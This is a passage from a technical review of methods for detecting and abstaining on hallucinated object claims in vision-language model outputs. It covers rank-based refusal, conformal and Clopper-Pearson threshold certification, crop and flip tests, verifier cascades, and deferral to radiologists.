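*CLOSE* doesn't need labelled calibration data because it uses ranks instead of probabilities. When the generator first mentions an object, the system pauses and, instead of using CLIP, asks the same model "Is there a *X* in this image?" and reads the probability of "yes". These probabilities aren't comparable across models. Rejecting the 35% of mentions with the lowest probabilities requires a cut-off of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5 7B and 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL 8B.

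The system therefore compares each new mention with a memory of earlier ones, which starts with mentions from 100 to 200 unlabelled images. A second score comes from a small classifier that reads the generator's hidden states. To train this classifier without labels, the system combines four signals, such as how little the hidden state changes when a plain grey image replaces the photograph. It treats the most suspicious 12.5% of mentions as false and the least suspicious half as true. The total risk is

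$$r = 0.7\,R(1 - p) + 0.3\,R(h)$$

where *p* is the probability of "yes", *h* is the classifier's score and *R* is a value's rank in the memory, divided by the memory's size. The builder chooses a refusal rate *q*, such as 20%, and the system refuses any mention riskier than 80% of those in the memory. It then goes back and makes the generator continue without that object. The threshold is updated every ten images, so it follows changes in the scores.

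With *q* at 20%, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.0% to 29.2%, and the captions named 2.8% fewer real objects. For Qwen3-VL, the share fell from 57.8% to 31.8%, and the captions named 3.2% fewer real objects. Most of the improvement came from asking the question and using ranks, since without the hidden-state classifier the share still fell to 30.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 33.8% for Qwen3-VL.

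The method is calibrated to refuse a set share of mentions, not to give the probability that a mention is true. In 18 test runs, the actual refusal rate stayed within 3.3 points of the target, but the method does not control how many of the released mentions are false. If a better generator made errors in only 5% of mentions, a system set to refuse 20% would still do so, and at least three-quarters of the refused objects would be real. *CLOSE* acknowledges this and recommends setting *q* for each model, which in practice requires some knowledge of that model's error rate. The researchers also used 1,160 labelled images during development to choose which layers to read and to set other values.

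Ranks can also fail when many scores are tied. On one set of images, Qwen3-VL's probability of "yes" rounded to exactly 1 for 55% of mentions at ordinary numerical precision. A system set to refuse 50% of mentions would have refused 90.7%. Higher precision brought this down to 49.5%.

Applying the same kind of threshold to CLIP's similarity scores would keep the refusal rate steady. But if the scores barely separated true claims from false ones, the system would refuse claims almost at random. Turning the ranks into probabilities would still require labelled claims.

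## Setting the abstention threshold and knowing what it guarantees

Even with well-calibrated probabilities, a builder has to decide how likely a claim must be to be true before the system releases it. That depends on how bad releasing a wrong claim is compared with having a person review it. Suppose it is 50 times as bad, and the reviewer is always right. If a claim has a probability *p* of being false, releasing it has an expected loss of 50*p* and reviewing it has a loss of 1, so releasing it is better only if *p* is below 2%.

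The rule hardly changes if the system deletes doubtful claims instead of sending them to a reviewer. If deleting a true claim carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty for deletion is 1 − *p*. Releasing the claim has a lower average penalty if *p* is below 1/51, or 1.96%.

### How much evidence a 2% limit needs

Suppose 20% of the generator's claims are false. Before the verifier scores a claim, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1. A 2% chance of error corresponds to odds of 49 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the score must multiply the odds by 49/4, or 12.25. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, means that the score must be about 12 times as common among true claims as among false ones.

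CLIP had an AUROC of 0.631 on LLaVA-1.5's claims about photographs. To estimate how often a verifier with this AUROC gives a likelihood ratio of 12.25, we assume that the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. We measure scores in standard deviations from the average score of false claims, so false claims average 0 and true claims average *d*.

1. The AUROC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. An AUROC of 0.63 gives *d* = 0.47.
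2. The likelihood ratio at a score *s* is exp(*ds* − *d*²/2).
3. Setting this to 12.25 and solving for *s* gives

$$s = \frac{\ln 12.25 + d^2/2}{d} = \frac{2.51 + 0.11}{0.47} \approx 5.57$$

4. A true claim would have to score 5.57 − 0.47 = 5.10 standard deviations above the average true claim. About one in six million does.

This verifier would send almost every claim to the reviewer. The table shows how much better a verifier has to be under the same assumptions.

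| AUROC | Gap between averages (*d*) | Share of true claims released |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.47 | About 1 in 6 million |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.6% |
| 0.82 | 1.29 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 53% |

Real scores don't have to follow bell curves, so the table may be too pessimistic. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each claim by how much more likely LLaVA-1.5 rated it with the real photograph than with a black image. On 1,440 claims about objects, half of them false, this score had an AUROC of 0.838. They could release 18% of the claims at a selective risk of 5%, while the bell-curve model predicts that about 8% could be released. Part of the difference may arise because they chose the threshold on the same claims they used to measure the risk. Even so, doubling the share of claims that the table gives for an AUROC of 0.63 would make no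 practical difference.

The cost rule applies to each claim, whereas a limit on selective risk applies to the average over all released claims. With an AUROC of 0.82, a 2% limit on the average would let the system release about 20% of true claims instead of 10%, because claims that are very likely true offset doubtful ones. But the claims just above the threshold would have about a 3.5% chance of being false, and under the cost rule they would be reviewed instead of released.

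### Risk-coverage curves and selective question answering

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. A builder can use it to find the highest coverage at an acceptable risk. Researchers have studied these curves most thoroughly in visual question answering, where a model gives a short answer to a question about an image or abstains.

In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues tested four models on VQA v2, a large collection of questions about images. The best, CLIP-ViL, was about 70% accurate when it had to answer everything. When they used the probability of its top answer as the confidence score, it could answer only 6.8% of questions at a risk of 1%. A perfect confidence score would have let it answer 65.7% at the same risk.

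They then trained a small network, called a selector, on 86,000 examples that the answering model had not trained on, to predict whether each answer was correct. The selector receives the model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined and the answer. Coverage at 1% risk rose to 15.7%. With a selector that received only the image or only the question, coverage at that risk was almost zero, so the gain depended on comparing the two.

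Whitehead and colleagues also defined a measure called Effective Reliability, which gives up to 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*c* for a completely wrong answer. If we ignore partly correct answers, the best policy is to answer when the chance of error is below 1/(1 + *c*), which is the deletion rule above. With *c* at 100, CLIP-ViL scored −2,163 points per 100 questions when it answered everything, 2.8 when it could abstain based on its top answer's probability, and 8.0 when it used the selector.

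Later studies improved coverage considerably. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) divided the training data into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine of them. They then trained the selector on how well each model did on the part it hadn't seen. This let the selector use all the data without learning from answers the models had memorized. With a stronger answering model, OFA-Large, coverage at 1% risk reached 32.9%.

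Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, changed how they trained the answering model itself. Their method learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It then samples 64 versions of the model and calculates confidence as the answer's average probability minus its standard deviation. With this method, BEiT-3 large answered 37.1% of questions at 1% risk, up from 32.2% after ordinary training. It still declined almost two-thirds of the questions, although it was about 79% accurate overall.

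These coverage figures are somewhat optimistic because the usual measure, as Wieczorek and colleagues point out, uses the test answers to set the threshold, while a deployed system has to fix its threshold beforehand. Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on validation questions worked reasonably well on test questions from the same collection.

Thresholds chosen on one set of questions can fail on another. Dancette and colleagues tested thresholds chosen on ordinary questions on a set in which 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, which people wrote to fool these models. Each wrong answer subtracted 100 points. When OFA-Large used its top answer's probability, its score per 100 questions fell from 6.3 to −2.5, so it would have done better by never answering. With the learned selector, the score was higher but still fell, from 18.8 to 10.3.

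### How ConfLVLM sets its threshold

Conformal prediction methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. ConfLVLM, Li and colleagues' claim filter, uses split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the training data.

The method gives each calibration response one number, the lowest threshold that would make the response acceptable. For response *i*, this is

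$$S_i = \inf\{\tau : \text{loss}_i(\tau) \le \lambda\}$$

where loss*ᵢ*(*τ*) measures the errors left after the system removes every claim that scores *τ* or less, and *λ* is the tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, *S* is simply the score of the response's highest-scoring false claim. The kitchen description has one false claim, about the bowl, so its *S* is 0.193. The street description has two, and the bus scores higher than the traffic light, so its *S* is 0.209. A response without false claims needs no filtering and goes at the bottom of the ranking.

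The system then sorts the *S* values from lowest to highest and uses one of them as the threshold for all new responses. With *n* calibration responses and a permitted failure rate *α*, it takes the value in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 400 responses and a failure rate of 10%, this is 401 × 0.9 = 360.9, which rounds up to 361, so the threshold is the 361st of the 400 values.

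The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. A new response also has an *S*, which is unknown because nobody has labelled its claims. The filter removes all the false claims if this *S* is no higher than the threshold. If the 400 old responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 401 is equally likely, the new *S* is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401. The chance that its rank is 361 or lower is 361/401, or just over 90%.

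The guarantee holds even if the verifier's scores are random. Some false claims would then score very high, so the threshold would rise and the system would delete nearly everything. A better verifier lets more true claims through, but it doesn't make the responses much more likely to be free of errors. Li and colleagues prove that with a zero tolerance and no ties, the probability of success exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), which is a quarter of a percentage point here.

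The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have collected. The real level for any one set varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for 400 responses and 4 points for 50. Li and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set over this range and found that the average stayed on target, while larger sets gave steadier results. A failure rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration responses, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

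### Results on photographs, X-rays and invoices

For photographs, Li and colleagues calibrated on 400 images and tested on 100, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Without filtering, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's responses contained an error. In the abstract, they call this the error rate of claims, but the body of the paper shows that it is the rate for responses.

The filter met its target with a CLIP verifier, zero tolerance and a permitted failure rate of 10%. The table shows what happened to the claims. The second and last columns are estimates from the published results, which include a comparison with random deletion.

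| Generator | False claims before filtering | False claims caught | Share of removed claims that were false | All claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33% | 95.3% | 34% | 91% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 25% | 94.5% | 25% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 16% | 93.6% | 16% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 85.0% | 5% | 84% |

As with LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2 earlier, the filter caught most of the false claims from all four generators mainly by removing most claims, true or false. About two in three of the claims it removed for LLaVA-1.5 were true, as were about 19 in 20 of those it removed for GPT-4o-mini.

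Because empty responses count as successes, the 10% limit doesn't limit the error rate among the answers users see. For LLaVA-1.5, Atabuzzaman and colleagues report an overall risk of 10.2%, which appears to be the share of all responses with any error. Dividing this by the 43% of responses that weren't empty gives the error rate of about 24% mentioned earlier. The same calculation gives about 27% for Phi-3.5 and 21% for Llama-3.2. These rates don't violate the guarantee, since a system that returned empty responses for 90% of images could meet a 10% limit even if every other response contained an error.

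A builder can keep more claims by tolerating some errors. In the study of photographs, an invented object added 3 to the loss and any other error added 1, so a tolerance of 3 allowed one invented object or three other errors. At this tolerance, half of Llama-3.2's responses had four claims or fewer after filtering, whereas three-quarters had at least ten before it.

Li and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to check claims about 500 chest X-rays, each from a different patient. GPT-4o labelled the claims by comparing them with a physician's report. A claim that contradicted the report added 3 to the loss, an implausible claim added 2, and a plausible claim that the report didn't mention added 1. That last group may include correct findings that the physician left out, which would make the filter too strict. For the report generator MAIRA-2, filtering with BiomedCLIP left fewer reports empty than filtering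 with the generator's own probabilities.

Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 more than halved the number of empty reports. But a report with a loss of 3 can contain one finding that directly contradicts the physician's. That report would still count as a success under the guarantee, so the guarantee is too weak for reports that go to a patient's doctor without review.

An experiment on 500 scanned invoices used LayoutLMv3, a document model rather than a CLIP-style encoder, as the verifier. A wrong number or date added 3 to the loss, a mistaken field or item added 2, and smaller errors such as misspellings added 1. The main test used a tolerance of 1, which allows one misspelling but no wrong total. With a permitted failure rate of 40%, filtering by LayoutLMv3's scores kept about 10% more of LLaVA-NeXT's content than filtering by LLaVA-NeXT's own scores, but up to four invoices in ten could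 still have a wrong total.

The score can also come from an object detector. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2026 method called CEBC uses conformal methods to calibrate a threshold for detector evidence, then edits or removes mentions of objects whose evidence falls below it. Unlike ConfLVLM, which can score any kind of claim, CEBC applies its threshold only to mentions of objects.

### Limiting the error rate of released claims

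A builder who cares about what users see can limit the selective risk directly. Suppose the builder fixes a threshold in advance, applies it to the calibration set and labels the *n* claims that pass. If *k* of them are false, the observed risk is *k*/*n*, but the real risk could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the labels. This upper limit *R* solves

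$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} R^j (1-R)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer false claims if the real risk is *R*. For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05.

The formula is much simpler when none of the released claims is false. The left side is then (1 − *R*)ⁿ, so

$$R = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

With 29 released claims and no errors, *R* is 9.8%, which certifies a limit of 10%. Certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 released claims with no errors. The next table gives the smallest number of released claims that certifies each limit at 95% confidence.

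| Limit on selective risk | No false claims | One false claim | Two false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Certifying the 2% limit from the cost rule takes at least 149 released claims. A builder should plan for more, because a verifier whose real risk is 1% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 149 claims. Only the claims above the threshold need labels, but the system may have to score many more to find them. If it releases a quarter of claims, it has to score about 1,200 to get 299 released ones.

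The formula assumes the claims are independent, but claims about the same photograph often aren't, since a dark or crowded image can cause several errors at once. Xu and colleagues therefore kept one claim per image in their certified tests. When they used the generator's own captions, they picked the claim at random. Keeping one claim per image gives every image equal weight, so the result may not match the error rate over all claims if long captions contain more errors.

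The Clopper-Pearson limit and ConfLVLM's guarantee are easy to confuse because a builder can set either one to 10%.

| | ConfLVLM with zero tolerance | Clopper-Pearson limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The share of responses with any false claim | The share of released claims that are false |
| How it treats an empty response | As a success | It ignores the response |
| What 10% means | On average over calibration sets, at least 90% of responses have no false claim | With 95% confidence, at most 10% of released claims are false |
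| What happens with a poor verifier | It deletes almost everything and meets the target | It may find no threshold that meets the limit |

For a system that shows users individual claims, the Clopper-Pearson limit is more informative, since deleting everything can't satisfy it.

### Correcting for several thresholds

The sample sizes above apply only if the builder chooses one threshold before looking at the labels. Builders usually try several and keep the one with the highest coverage. Each additional threshold they try makes it more likely that an unsafe one will look safe by luck.

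The Bonferroni correction divides *δ* by the number of thresholds. With 17 thresholds and 95% confidence overall, each threshold must pass at *δ* = 0.05/17, or about 0.003. The probability that any unsafe threshold passes is then at most 5%. The builder must choose the 17 thresholds without using the calibration set, for example by spacing them evenly over the possible range of scores.

This correction roughly doubles the required sample size for a 2% limit, from 149 released claims without an error to 289. Further thresholds add less because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. Trying 1,000 would raise it to 491. The builder can avoid the correction by choosing a threshold on one part of the labelled data and certifying only that threshold on the rest.

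Xu and colleagues tested thresholds with and without the correction on 3,000 claims about objects. Their scores combined several views of each image, and they allowed a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold. With the correction, the risk on held-out claims never exceeded the limit in 300 random splits. Without it, the risk exceeded the limit in 11% to 21% of splits, depending on the limit. When they just chose a threshold whose observed risk met the limit, it failed about half the time. Some failures are due to chance in the test half, but a failure rate near half is expected when a threshold has no safety margin.

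The correction can loosen the guaranteed limit when a method tries many thresholds. Atabuzzaman and colleagues allow for up to 20,000 thresholds but still test each one at 10%, so the limit they can guarantee for all of them is 17.0%.

Certification also reduces coverage. Using a single view of each image, Xu and colleagues could release 14% of the 3,000 claims at a certified limit of 5%, 23% at 10% and 28% at 20%. They also tested one object claim from each of 1,563 captions generated by LLaVA-1.5. Of these claims, 20.6% were false, close to the 20% in the cost example.

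| Certified limit on selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 75% |

The score had an AUROC of 0.769, well above CLIP's 0.631 on the same generator's claims, but the system still couldn't release any claims under a 5% error limit. Half the claims, about 780, were available for calibration. With 17 thresholds and 90% confidence, certifying that limit takes at least 101 released claims with no errors, and no threshold met this requirement reliably. The 2% limit from the cost rule would be even harder to certify.

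CLIP did no better in a smaller comparison by Xu and colleagues. Its similarity score had an AUROC of 0.785 on 360 claims. The AUROC was probably this high because the false claims named randomly chosen absent objects, which are easier to reject than plausible ones. Even with a limit of 20%, CLIP's certified coverage was zero. Only half the claims were available for calibration, so the zero coverage reflects the small sample as well as the quality of the score.

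### Groups and new data

A guarantee on the overall risk doesn't limit the risk for each type of claim. Suppose the system releases 1,000 claims, of which 900 name objects and 100 give counts. If 45 of the object claims and 55 of the count claims are false, the overall risk is 10%, but the risk is 5% for objects and 55% for counts. Li and colleagues note that ConfLVLM's guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, and that medical systems may need separate guarantees for different groups of patients.

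A builder can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but this takes more data. To certify a 10% limit on the error rate in each of five groups, with 95% confidence in all five together, the builder needs at least 44 released claims per group without an error, or 220 in total. For a single pooled limit, 29 are enough. But more data won't give a useful threshold for claims about counts if the verifier can't tell true ones from false ones.

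Both guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. A new generator, a different prompt, another way of splitting claims or a different kind of photograph can break this assumption. A change to the score, such as adding extra looks at the image, can also break it. The formulas cannot detect this, so the system may go on reporting a 10% limit that no longer holds.

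The usual remedy is to recalibrate on the new data. *SAVER* (2026), which decides when a system for extracting information from text and images should use the image, recalibrates on a small labelled sample from the new domain. Among the thresholds whose Clopper-Pearson limit stays below the target, it chooses the one with the highest coverage. With only 30 released claims in the sample, the builder of a claim verifier can certify a limit of 10% at best, and only if they test one preset threshold and find no errors.

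## Looking again before abstaining

Before deciding whether to release or withhold a claim, a verifier can gather more evidence by zooming in on part of the image, altering the image or asking a further question. The aim is to recover true claims that a strict threshold would withhold. At a selective risk of 5%, for instance, Xu and colleagues had to withhold 82% of their object claims.

### Zooming in on borderline claims

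Xu and colleagues call their method Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA). Its base score, as in that test, is the generator's average log-probability per token with the photograph minus the average with a black image. The system then works as follows:

1. It computes the base score from the whole photograph.
2. If the score lies outside a borderline band, such as −1 to 1, the system keeps it.
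3. If the score lies inside the band, the system also computes the claim's log-probability for five large, overlapping crops, one at each corner and one in the centre.
4. It takes the highest log-probability from any view and subtracts the value for the black image.
5. It releases the claim if the final score reaches the threshold.

For a claim inside the band, the final score is

$$s = \max(\ell(x), \ell(x_1), \ldots, \ell(x_5)) - \ell(\text{black})$$

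where *ℓ* is the average log-probability, *x* is the photograph and *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the crops. In one example, a true claim about a kite had a base score of 0.08, and a crop that zoomed in on the kite raised it to 1.30.

Taking the maximum score over the crops suits claims about objects because one clear view is enough to show that an object is there. Averaging works less well because most crops miss the object. On a subset of 360 claims, the AUROC was 0.807 without crops, 0.817 with the average and 0.842 with the maximum.

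Taking the maximum can only raise a score, so this kind of second look can recover a true claim that scored too low but can't expose a false one. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a system that uses crops to expose false claims. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave an 85% probability to a fork being on a table that had none. The system treated the model's scattered attention over the table as a sign of uncertainty and looked at that area more closely, which corrected the answer.

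### Why the old threshold stops working

Suppose a builder sets a threshold of 0.50 on the base scores, then adds the crops without changing the threshold. The table shows four claims with invented scores, all inside the band.

| Claim | True? | Base score | Score after crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the table | Yes | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Cat on the windowsill | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Bowl of fruit next to the laptop | No | 0.20 | 0.60 |
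| Traffic light | No | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With the base scores, the system releases only the claim about the laptop, and the selective risk is zero. After the crops, it also releases the true claim about the cat and the false claim about the bowl. The bowl claim may pass because a round plate looks more like a bowl in close-up. One of the three released claims is now false. The threshold of 0.50 was safe for the base scores, but the crops raise the scores of false claims too.

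A threshold of 0.70, chosen from the scores after crops, releases the laptop and the cat and withholds the bowl. This doubles coverage compared with the base scores, and no released claim is false. Four claims are too few to certify anything, but Xu and colleagues saw the same thing on 3,000 real claims. When they kept the old threshold for a limit of 10%, the system released 60% of claims and exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of the data.

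Calibrating on the final score restores the guarantee because calibration claims and new claims then go through the same procedure. The crops, the band and the maximum become part of the score. The builder has to fix this procedure before looking at the calibration set. For example, the band can't be "the middle third of the calibration scores", even though that rule uses no labels. Each calibration claim would then affect how it is scored, while a new claim would not.

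A fixed procedure can still vary the number of crops it examines for each claim. It can examine them one at a time and stop once the score passes the threshold, because further crops couldn't lower the score. With CLIP-chosen crops and a 10% limit, stopping early reduced the average number of crops from 5 to 3.96 without changing any decision.

### How many claims a second look recovers

The next table gives the certified coverage on the 3,000 object claims, with one claim per image and LLaVA-1.5 as the generator.

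| Limit on selective risk | Whole image only | Crops for every claim | Crops for borderline claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 41% | 42% |

At 10%, looking again at every claim was no better than not looking again, because it gave each false claim five more chances to score well. Using crops only for borderline claims avoided some of these errors and needed about two extra passes per claim.

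At the 5% error limit, the second look reduced coverage, largely because of the correction for multiple tests. The system chose among 119 combinations of seven bands and 17 thresholds, which raised the minimum number of error-free released claims needed to certify the limit from 101 to 139. The whole-image method's coverage also fell under the stricter correction, from 14% to 4%.

The false claims in this test named absent objects that the researchers had sampled. A more realistic test used the claims in LLaVA-1.5's own captions, and 20.6% of those claims were false. BCEA raised the certified coverage from 24% to 34% at a 10% limit, but it still certified nothing at 5% and made almost no difference at 20%.

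The evidence for newer generators is weaker. On 487 object claims, crops raised the AUROC of Qwen3-VL's score from 0.67 to 0.76, but the certified coverage at a 20% limit rose only from 1% to 4%. This small gain is partly due to the small sample, and may also be due to the base score. When asked directly whether an object was present, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in *CLOSE*. A builder could ask the same question about each crop and use the highest probability of "yes" as the score.

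### Looking again with a CLIP-style encoder

The statistical argument works for any score, so a builder could replace the generator's log-probabilities with CLIP similarities and calibrate on the highest similarity. It is unknown whether this would recover many claims. Xu and colleagues tested CLIP as a score only on whole images.

Checking a crop of the image before abstaining may improve the result somewhat. A crop contains fewer objects, and *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the similarity between an image and the name of an object in it falls as the image contains more objects. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the similarity between the name and random noise. A crop can also move an object from the edge to the centre, where CLIP represents it better.

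Other ways of focusing an encoder on an object are less dependable. Chew and colleagues used a detector to draw red boxes around objects before passing the image to the encoder. For off-centre objects, this raised one EVA-02 encoder's accuracy by 33.9 percentage points but lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's by 10.1.

CLIP can also choose the crops and leave the scoring to the generator. Xu and colleagues had it pick the five windows most similar to "a photo of a [object]". This increased the average score gain for small objects from 0.25 to 0.43 and the AUROC from 0.862 with fixed crops to 0.882. However, it made almost no difference to certified coverage when the system looked again at all 3,000 claims.

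If CLIP both chooses the crops and scores them, the result is just the highest similarity among all the candidate windows, so the choosing step adds nothing. A crop of a plate that CLIP misclassifies as a bowl would be chosen and scored highly for the same reason. If the generator judges the crop instead, a second model could at least give a different answer.

### Flip tests for left and right

Zooming in doesn't help with "The mug is to the left of the plate", since both objects are present whether the claim is true or false. A flip test compares the claim's log-probability for the photograph with its log-probability for the mirror image:

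$$s_{\text{flip}} = \ell(x) - \ell(\text{mirror image of } x)$$

The score should be positive if the mug is on the left, because mirroring makes the claim false, and negative if the mug is on the right, because mirroring makes the claim true. Scoring claims this way raised LLaVA-1.5's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77 on 996 claims about the two largest objects in a picture.

The altered image has to reverse the truth of the claim and still look like an ordinary photograph. Turning the image upside down to check "above" and "below" gave an AUROC of 0.50, probably because upside-down scenes are unusual. Xu and colleagues found no alteration that worked for counts, colours or relative sizes.

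The flip test fails with ordinary CLIP scores. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tried it on ten CLIP-style encoders with photographs of two objects. After they corrected for a general tendency to score unmirrored photographs higher, accuracy was between 47.1% and 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The correction matters because one encoder scored the original photograph higher 63.1% of the time with the right caption, but also 62.1% of the time with the opposite caption.

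The image vectors did contain the missing information. A linear classifier trained on the difference between the vectors of a photograph and its mirror image could tell left from right 77% to 99% of the time. But the direction that separates left from right in the image vectors is nearly at right angles to the difference between the "left" and "right" caption vectors, so the cosine doesn't reflect it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead located the named objects using the encoder's vectors for small patches of the image. Their method needs no training and reached 89% to 99% on the same flip test. A builder with access to the patch vectors could use it to check claims about left and right.

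### Asking follow-up questions

An earlier method, ReCoVERR, looks for more evidence by asking questions. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says a floor has tiles in two colours but isn't confident. When asked which colours, the model confidently answers "red and white", which supports its first answer.

A language model writes up to ten rounds of ten follow-up questions, and the vision-language model answers them. The system keeps an answer only if the vision-language model is confident in it and it changes the probability of the original answer by at least 0.2. If a language model estimates that the original answer is at least 90% probable given the kept answers, the system releases the original answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

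With a risk limit of 10% on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need some general knowledge, LLaVA-1.5 answered 25.1% of questions with a confidence threshold alone and 45.4% with ReCoVERR. But the actual risk rose from 8.2% to 11.3%, which exceeds the limit. With a limit of 20%, the model answered 59.3% of questions using the threshold alone, at an actual risk of 16.5%. Interpolating between the two threshold results suggests that lowering the threshold would have let the model answer about 38% of questions at a risk of 11.3%. The extra evidence would then account for only seven or eight points of the 20-point gain.

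ReCoVERR doesn't guarantee that risk stays within the chosen limit, because the builder sets the confidence threshold before adding the follow-up questions and doesn't recalibrate the whole procedure. With the same 10% limit, the overshoot was larger for BLIP2, an older model, whose risk reached 14.3%.

### Putting a cheap encoder before a stronger checker

A cascade runs a low-compute checker first and uses a stronger method for the claims that the first can't settle. The first checker is a CLIP-style encoder that scores every claim, and a calibration curve turns the scores into probabilities. The system releases claims that are very likely true, deletes those that are very likely false and checks the rest with the stronger method, such as the generator's own yes/no probability or a larger model.

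Let *c*₁ be the cost of an encoder check, *c*₂ the cost of a stronger check and *u* the share of claims that the encoder passes on. Let *e* be the average extra loss from errors when the encoder settles a claim instead of the stronger checker, in the same units. The encoder earns its place if

$$(1-u)(c_2 - e) > c_1$$

Suppose that 20% of claims are false, and that an encoder check uses 1 unit of compute and a stronger check uses 50. The encoder releases claims that are at least 95% likely to be true and deletes those that are at least 90% likely to be false. If the scores of true and false claims again follow bell curves of equal width, the checks use the following amounts of compute, leaving errors aside.

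| Encoder's AUROC | Claims it settles | Cost compared with the stronger checker alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.1% | 102% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 92% |
| 0.82 | 24% | 78% |
| 0.90 | 45% | 57% |

CLIP scored only 0.63 on LLaVA-1.5's claims about photographs and lower on those from newer generators, so using it as a first stage would only add computation. An encoder might still be useful for types of claim it judges better, or for a specialist subject.

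Errors can outweigh the saving. At an AUROC of 0.82, about 2.7% of the claims the encoder releases are false. If the stronger checker would have caught half of these, the cascade is worth using only when preventing one released error would not justify running about 70 stronger checks. That might be true for holiday photographs but hardly for medical reports.

A first stage also saves little time if the stronger checker is already fast. The yes/no questions in *CLOSE* take little time because the generator reuses its stored computations for the image. At a refusal rate of 20%, asking these questions and rewriting the refused parts added 7% to Qwen3-VL's running time and 14% to LLaVA-1.5's, so a first stage could save at most that much.

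A cascade makes more sense when the second stage is expensive. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained 7-billion-parameter model as the first stage and a group of larger models and detectors as the second. Sending only 34.2% of samples to the second stage reduced the cost per sample from about $0.12 to $0.05 and the time from about 15 seconds to 6. The cascade's average of the F1 scores for true and false claims was 80.5, compared with 78.9 for the first stage alone. These results cover images, video and audio, and the first stage is far larger than a CLIP encoder.

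The first stage can also supply a location instead of a verdict. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) found no single detector threshold that worked for all images, so it used the detector to propose a region and then asked Qwen2-VL 7B whether the object was there. Qwen2-VL correctly confirmed a flag that the detector had scored at only 0.41.

The stronger checker can't correct a false claim that the encoder has already released. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured a similar failure with language models that solved maths problems. The same checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, whose mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, a stronger checker accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so much of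 the saving disappeared.

A builder can look for errors among the claims the encoder releases by also sending a random sample of them to the stronger checker and having people label some of them. To certify the cascade, the builder should freeze both stages, then label a fresh sample of the claims that either stage releases and compute one Clopper-Pearson limit on their overall error rate. A separate limit for the encoder's releases would show whether they are riskier than the rest, but it would need more labels.

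## Handing doubtful claims to a person and keeping the system calibrated

When neither the verifier nor a stronger checker can settle a claim, a high-stakes system has to pass it to a person. Suppose a generator drafts a chest X-ray report that includes "There is no pneumothorax", and the verifier gives this claim only a 60% chance of being true. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and decide. But radiologists have limited time, and how the system presents the question can influence their answer.

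Some hospitals already have people check AI drafts. In a prospective study described in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited drafts from the model Janus-Pro-CXR, and a senior radiologist finalized the reports. The juniors' reports averaged 4.37 for quality, compared with 4.11 for juniors who worked without drafts. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes an institution that used AI drafts for X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024, with peer review of the assisted readings. There seems to be no public documentation of a deployed product that checks each claim with a CLIP-style verifier, although companies may use one without saying so.

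### What to defer, and to whom

The system can defer a single claim or the whole case to a reviewer. A single claim takes less time to check, but a reviewer who only answers "Is there a pneumothorax?" may not notice a fracture that the draft leaves out. The verifier can't flag the fracture either, because it scores only what the generator wrote.

Sending a whole case to a person whenever one claim is flagged can use up most of the time saved. If a report has ten claims and the verifier flags 26% of claims independently, 95% of reports will have at least one flag. Flags probably cluster in difficult images, so the actual share would be lower. Where a radiologist has to sign every report, it makes sense to have them read the whole image and use the flags to mark claims that need a second look.

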